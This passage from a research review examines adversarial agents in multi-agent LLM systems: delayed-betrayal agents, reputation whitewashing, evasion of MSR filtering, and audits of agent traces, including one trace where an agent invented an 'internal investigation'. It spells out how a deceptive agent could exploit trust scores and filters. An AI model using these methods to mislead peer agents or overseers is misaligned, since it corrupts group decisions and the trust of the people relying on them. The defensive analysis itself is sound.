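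reliability of a peer = Σ (similarity × correct) / Σ similarity

Similarity measures how close the peer's current response is to its response in the stored case, and "correct" is 1 if the stored response was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose agent 1 retrieves three cases in which agent 7's responses have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to its current one, and agent 7 was right only in the second. Its reliability is 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.30. Values below 0.45 get a "low confidence" label and values above 0.55 get a "high confidence" label, so agent 1 sees agent 7's message labeled "low confidence".

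The labels helped agents with the right answer keep it when most of the group started with a wrong one. On engineering questions with Qwen2.5-7B, these agents switched to a wrong answer 25.5% of the time with labels and 41.0% without them. The labels reduced such switching in nine of twelve combinations of model and question set. Overall gains were smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full system averaged 60.7%, compared with 57.1% for ordinary debate and 59.3% for a vote over nine independent answers. These experiments tested resistance to honest mistakes shared by several agents and did not test resistance to lies.

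### An agent that waits before it lies

Agent 7 could answer honestly until its operator's chosen question comes up. Neither Ebrahimi and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested such an agent. Credibility scoring can't stop its first lie, because the score changes only after the group has answered. Later lies would also keep much of their weight. If agent 7 has reached the maximum score of 1.0 and the judge blames it alone for every wrong answer, each lie lowers its score by 8.6% when η is 0.1. It could mislead the group eight times before its score fell below 0.5, the starting score for a newcomer.

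The memory in Jin and colleagues' system doesn't change once the agents are in use, so it would never record a later lie. The reliability formula has another weakness. It divides by total similarity, so an agent that was right in every retrieved case gets a reliability of 1.0 even if its current response barely resembles any of them.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this kind of averaging. In the paper, an orchestrator sends each task to the agent with the best record in the relevant skill and uses evidence from related skills when that record is sparse. An agent with one perfect result in an easy skill and no record in the target skill gets an estimate of 1.0, however little weight the related evidence has. The orchestrator then chooses it over an honest specialist that succeeds nine times out of ten. In the paper's test, the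 gap in true ability between the best agent and the chosen one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Verifying the record wouldn't help, because the easy result can be genuine. Ignoring related skills when an agent has no direct record limits the attack, but an attacker can still get around this rule with some effort.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test of delayed betrayal. Its adversarial agents write code normally until a trigger appears, then send harmful instructions or code. An LLM screens every instruction and sends doubtful ones to a jury of trusted agents. An agent's trust score is the share of its evidence that is good, with an unsafe act counting for much more than a safe one. If the score falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a clean copy.

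DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter system that removed an agent after a single violation blocked 94.8% of attacks, but its task completion rate was 66.5%, compared with 84.9% for DynaTrust. Most of DynaTrust's protection didn't depend on the trust record. Without it, the rest of the system, including the jury, still blocked about 80% of attacks on average across 20 combinations of framework and model. The screening model alone blocked less than 10%. Both the screening model and the jury look for harmful instructions, so they wouldn't detect an agent that answers 15 instead of 12.

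An attacker with a long record of safe acts can also commit more unsafe ones before losing trust. If an unsafe act counts ten times as much as a safe one, an agent with 9 safe acts falls below a trust score of 0.3 on its third unsafe act, while an agent with 90 does so on its 22nd. The jury is also vulnerable because it weights each juror's vote by trust multiplied by self-reported confidence, so an adversarial agent that has earned a place on the jury can still gain weight by claiming to be certain.

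### An agent that returns under a new identity

An agent with a bad record can abandon its identity and register a new one, which *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls whitewashing. In the credibility example, agent 7's score fell to 0.40 after two questions. If it returned as agent 8, it would start again at 0.5. Neither Ebrahimi and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested this.

Starting newcomers with a very low score would remove the incentive, but it would also penalize honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as a social harm inherent in systems where identities are easy to create. The penalty would be especially severe in credibility scoring, because each update multiplies the old score. With η at 0.1 in a group of seven, a newcomer starting at 0.05 would need 163 questions to reach 0.5, even if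 the group answered every question correctly and the newcomer always received twice the average share of the credit.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. This would let a group carry an agent's bad record over to a new identity under the same person. The group also needs to know that the agent answering is the one that earned the record. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent only by its place in the workflow. If a call fails and the orchestrator retries it, an attacker's program can answer from that place and would inherit any good record attached to it.

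DynaTrust deliberately replaces a bad agent with a copy that has a clean trust score. This makes sense if the problem lies in the old agent's memory, but if the attacker can corrupt the copy in the same way, the replacement restores the attacker's influence.

### When nobody checks the answers

A record of past performance is only as accurate as the information about who was right. Accuracy dropped sharply when Ebrahimi and colleagues tested unreliable judges, the setup closest to a task whose answers nobody checks. Jin and colleagues used the correct answers from their benchmarks. They suggest that a verifier model or the result of running code could replace these answers, and warn that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

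*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to weight agents without relying on checked answers. An agent gains credibility when support for the option it backed rises, and gains more if it backed that option early. The method penalizes sudden rises in support from agents with low credibility. In a simulation where 70 out of 100 LLM agents initially favored a false theory, the community reached the true one faster with this method than with equal votes or votes weighted by financial stake.

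The method assumes that agents usually shift their support toward the correct answer. If agent 7 is the first to back the answer 15 and persuades two others, support for 15 rises and so does agent 7's credibility. He et al. acknowledge that the method can fail when manipulation drives the changes in support.

### Discarding extreme numbers

If agents have to agree on a number, they can limit an adversary's influence without knowing anything about its past. In mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) filtering, each agent sorts the numbers it received, drops the f lowest and f highest, and averages some or all of the rest to get its next proposal. They repeat this until their numbers are close together. Like the geometric median in DecentLLMs, the filter limits how far an extreme value can pull the result.

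Suppose five honest agents propose 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, while two adversaries propose 0 and 50. With f = 2, each agent drops the two lowest numbers (0 and 10) and the two highest (14 and 50), then averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12. If there are at most f adversaries, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. This is because if an adversary's number remains, f dropped numbers lie above it and f lie below it. The other adversaries proposed at most f − 1 of the dropped numbers on each side, so each side includes at least one honest proposal.

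Anand and Pappas tested this filter on 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The agents had to agree on any integer from 0 to 50, and each could see everyone's proposals from the previous round. Under the classical bound, some procedure can guarantee agreement among 15 honest agents despite seven adversaries, but agents following a prompt won't necessarily find it. Without the filter, the agents often failed with far fewer adversaries, and more rounds didn't reliably help.

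In the main test, each agent received only the filtered proposals and chose its next number with the LLM instead of taking an average. Agreement rose to about 100%. Anand and Pappas also fixed f at 6, as a designer might who knew only an upper limit on the number of adversaries. In ten trials per setting, the honest agents agreed as follows:

| Adversaries | Without the filter | With the filter |
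|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row shows that the filter helps even without an adversary. With 15 agents, it drops six proposals from each end and leaves only three near the middle. A small model can probably settle on one number more easily when it sees three similar proposals instead of 15 scattered ones, so some of the improvement comes from making the task easier.

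### Adversaries that stay within the range

The filter also kept working with more than seven adversaries, where the theory no longer guarantees agreement. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound allows for the strongest possible adversary, and the ones in their experiments were much weaker. They prompted some adversaries to push toward the top of the range and others toward the bottom, and the filter removes values at both ends. The adversaries also had no information about the filter.

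An adversary that knew about the filter could propose numbers from the middle of the honest range. Suppose the five honest agents again propose 10 to 14, but both adversaries send 11 to one honest agent and 13 to another. After filtering, the first agent is left with 11, 11 and 12, and the second with 12, 13 and 13. Their averages are 11.3 and 12.7, so the two agents still disagree, although neither received a suspicious number.

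If every honest agent takes the average, this attack only delays agreement, because the honest proposals get closer together each round. But LLM agents don't follow a fixed rule, and in this game they must all end on exactly the same integer, so a small push each round might be enough to keep them apart. Anand and Pappas's agents broadcast one number to everyone, so an adversary can't send different numbers to different agents. It could still watch which numbers the honest agents were moving toward and keep proposing the less popular one.

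Ju and colleagues provide some evidence that smarter adversaries do more damage. In their game, agents try to gather at one position on a line. An attacker trained to choose both its position and its messages was more effective than one that always jumped to the end of the line farthest from the honest agents.

In both games, the agents can settle on any number as long as they all pick the same one. But when a question has a correct answer, the filter can discard it. If the correct answer is 12, and only agents 1 and 2 give it while the other five answer 15, dropping the two lowest and two highest numbers removes both correct answers. Lee and colleagues' adaptation of the filter to text avoids this problem because it drops answers by rating instead of by size.

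## What records of running systems show

In the experiments so far, researchers put the adversary into the group themselves. Logs of agents at ordinary work can show whether the same weaknesses appear when nobody stages an attack. In 78 of the 147 such logs examined in an August 2026 study (53.1%), an orchestrator accepted a single result without cross-checking it. The study describes the runs as benign, so the figure measures exposure to attack, not how often attacks happen.

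### Where the logs came from

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* calls its material "production traces". A trace is a step-by-step log of one run, made up of spans that each record one step, such as a call to a model or a tool. But these traces came from a research project, not a product in use. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, produced them at the company Patronus AI by running agents on two public benchmarks.

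For GAIA, a set of hard questions that mostly require web research, Deshpande and colleagues used an open-source system with two agents. A manager plans the work and writes the answer, and a search agent browses the web. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in real software, they used a single agent and gave it extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to induce more errors. Percentages elsewhere in the August study imply that 116 of its 147 traces came from GAIA and 31 from SWE-bench.

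Four annotators with software engineering experience read the traces span by span and marked the location, type and impact of each error. Reviewers then rechecked 63 traces and changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, though reviewers may be more likely to keep a label they can see than to choose the same one independently.

These annotators were looking for ordinary mistakes, such as invented facts and badly formatted output. The August researchers then sorted the 836 labeled errors again, this time for weaknesses an attacker could use. They kept an error if planted content or a false signal could trigger it, it recurred at the same position in several traces, and it corrupted later steps. This left 452 errors in 108 traces, which they divided into four classes, one of which is accepting a single unchecked result. They give no agreement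 figure for this second sorting. It needs more judgment than the first because a log of a benign run doesn't show what an attacker could have triggered.

### What the 53.1% counts

The class contains 110 errors, of which 97.3% are rated high-impact. Among all errors in the same GAIA traces, the share is only 47%, based on the counts in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025).

The trace that the researchers chose to illustrate the class doesn't fit it well. In trace 5e5dc94e, the orchestrator planned four retrieval steps. At the second step, it gave its final answer without having carried out any of them, and wrote "I know from the literature...". No subagent had reported anything, so the orchestrator had no peer's claim to accept or check, and an attacker who controlled the search agent would have had no influence on this run.

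The 31 SWE-bench traces don't fit either, since a lone agent has no subagents. The researchers don't say how many of the 78 traces are from SWE-bench, so the share of GAIA traces could be anywhere from 41% (47 traces, if all 31 are included) to 67% (78 traces, if none are). Even in GAIA, the manager had only one search agent, so it couldn't compare reports from several subagents and could only repeat the request or check the answer itself.

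In another way, the count may be too low, because it includes only cases that the annotators had already marked as errors. If the search agent returned a correct answer and the manager used it unchecked, there was no error to mark, but a compromised search agent could have exploited the same lack of checking. A better measure would be how often a manager does anything to check the results it receives, correct or not, before using them.

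All 147 traces also have a perfect security score in TRAIL, but that score covers only unsafe code and harmful use of outside services, so benign runs should score well on it. The August researchers conclude from these scores that existing evaluation tools can't detect these weaknesses, but the scores don't show that any tool was used to look for unchecked results and missed them. The study's staged attacks come from a separate simulation and add little to the trace evidence. The researchers rank prompt injection as the most effective of four attacks, although it has the lowest success rate in their reported results.

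### Missing and faulty checks in a larger collection

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labeled failures in 1,642 traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Of these failures, 8.2% were missing or incomplete verification, 9.1% were incorrect verification, and 1.9% were cases in which an agent ignored another agent's input.

These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents skip a check without a failure following. They also don't isolate the failure that matters most here, wrongly accepting a peer's input, because the classification has no category for it. The nearest category is incorrect verification, which isn't limited to claims from peers. If agent 1 abandoned 12 because agent 7 insisted on 15, an annotator might put the mistake in that category or in another.

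The 1.9% also depends on the kind of system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the same classification to agents that can consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, verification failures were again common, but when an outside rule decided when to consult, ignoring the advice also became a substantial source of failure. The label for ignoring a peer doesn't distinguish between mistakenly rejecting correct advice and defending against a lie.

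Annotators agreed fairly well on these labels. Agreement is usually measured by kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Three experts reached 0.88 on 15 traces, and an LLM labeling traces reached 0.77 against human annotators. Agreement was lower in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three annotators used four broader categories derived from the same classification. Their kappa was 0.62 for the main category of a failure, and all three picked the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases. Annotators with a complete log can therefore disagree about where a run went wrong, even when they don't have to judge whether someone caused the failure on purpose.

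### No reported attack on a deployed group

None of these sources reports a deployed group of agents whose decision changed because an attacker had compromised its lead agent or sent a false confidence score. The main text of the survey by Yang and colleagues reports no such incident either.

Most of what researchers know about these attacks comes from laboratory experiments. Of the 44 works in Yang and colleagues' survey that mainly evaluate security, 42 fix the group's membership before the run starts. The other two let agents create further agents, but only under one administrator. Ten of the 44 use deception games or negotiations, and many others use invented tasks with preset roles. Yang and colleagues warn that a weakness demonstrated in such a setting may not be common in deployed systems.

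The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker interferes with one deployed run in a thousand. A random sample of 147 runs would then contain no attack 86% of the time, and a sample of 1,642 would contain none 19% of the time. An investigator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one attack. Researchers generated the traces in the collections by Deshpande and colleagues and by Cemri and colleagues, so these aren't random samples of deployed runs.

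Rare problems are hard to find even among ordinary failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained about 81% of the labels, and finding 99% took 2,000 runs. One of the rarest was sycophancy, a tendency to go along with others that a persuasive adversary would try to exploit. Sycophancy may actually be rare, or logs may seldom show why an agent changed its answer.

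Outsiders also can't inspect many deployed systems. Cemri and colleagues note that closed products such as Manus may not provide full traces. Operators can read the logs but may have no reason to, since *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. Reading full logs is slow, because the GAIA traces in TRAIL average about 287,000 tokens and the longest has 7.5 million. Deshpande and colleagues tried to automate the work, but the best model they tested identified both the type and the location of an error only 18% of the time on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. Those models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

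An investigator who finds a suspicious run might still mistake an attack for an ordinary failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases that resemble the attacks in this literature, although it mentions no adversary. In one, a chain of agents committed to a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. An adversary reporting false confidence could leave much the same record. In the other, a minority of agents had the right view but gave it up when their peers criticized it, and a persuasive adversary could leave a similar record.

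### What a log would have to record

To tell an attack from an ordinary failure, an investigator needs to know how the group reached its answer. Suppose agents 1 to 4 start with the correct answer, 12, and agents 5 to 7 with 15. All the agents except agent 7 report a confidence of 0.80. Agent 7 reports 1.0, and the others copy it. Each addition to the log reveals more:

| What the log keeps | What an investigator can see | What is still unclear |
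|---|---|---|
| The group's answer | The group returned 15 | Whether any agent disagreed |
| Final votes | All seven agents voted for 15 | Whether they reached it independently |
| Answers before discussion | 12 was ahead by four to three | What changed four agents' answers |
| Stated confidence | Agent 7 reported 1.0 and the rest 0.80 | Whether the others saw that score |
| Who read which message, and when | Agents 1 to 4 read agent 7's message just before they switched | Whether the score or the argument moved them |

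The answers agents give before discussion are especially valuable to log. When Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT on complete graphs, agents switched answers only in the first round of discussion, so a log that began with the second round would have missed the switches. For a weighted vote, the log must also include the weight that the aggregation rule gave each score.

If the group has a leader, the log should show who led each round, how that agent became leader, and every proposal and vote, including failed ones. It should also keep any results that an orchestrator received but didn't use. If agent 7 is the orchestrator and returns 15, its answer alone looks like an honest mistake. A record that four of the six other agents had sent it 12 would give an investigator a reason to look further.

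The agents shouldn't write this log. In trace 5a6c5ld5 of the August study, an agent claimed that an "internal investigation" using the search agent supported its conclusion, but the trace has no span for the search agent. The invented claim was discovered only because the surrounding software kept its own record of every call. That record should also identify the program behind each reply. In 45 of the 147 traces, agents repeated a failed tool call without checking that the new reply came from the same source. Even a separate log can be trusted only if the system that stores it can be trusted, and Yang and colleagues include control of the logging service among the positions an attacker might hold.

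Few evaluations record how one event led to another. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues examined, 20 use full traces, but only one of those includes an explicit graph of how events depended on each other. Yang and colleagues recommend a graph that connects messages, memory changes, tool results and delegated tasks, from the first event an attacker influenced to the final harm. They add that the graph doesn't prove causation, so investigators should also replay the run with one element changed.

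In the example, an investigator could restore the first answers and run the discussion 20 times with agent 7's score at 1.0 and 20 times with it at 0.80. If the group answered "15" in 18 of the runs at 1.0 but only 5 of the runs at 0.80, the score would clearly have affected the group's answer. This replay is possible only if the log also preserves the model versions, the settings and the state of any files or web pages the agents used.

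Even a successful replay can't show that agent 7 lied, because an honest but overconfident agent would have had the same effect. Evidence of an attack is more likely to be in agent 7's inputs, such as altered instructions or a planted document, so the log should include them too. If an outsider runs agent 7 on their own machine, the group can't record those inputs and may never learn whether the agent was adversarial or merely wrong.
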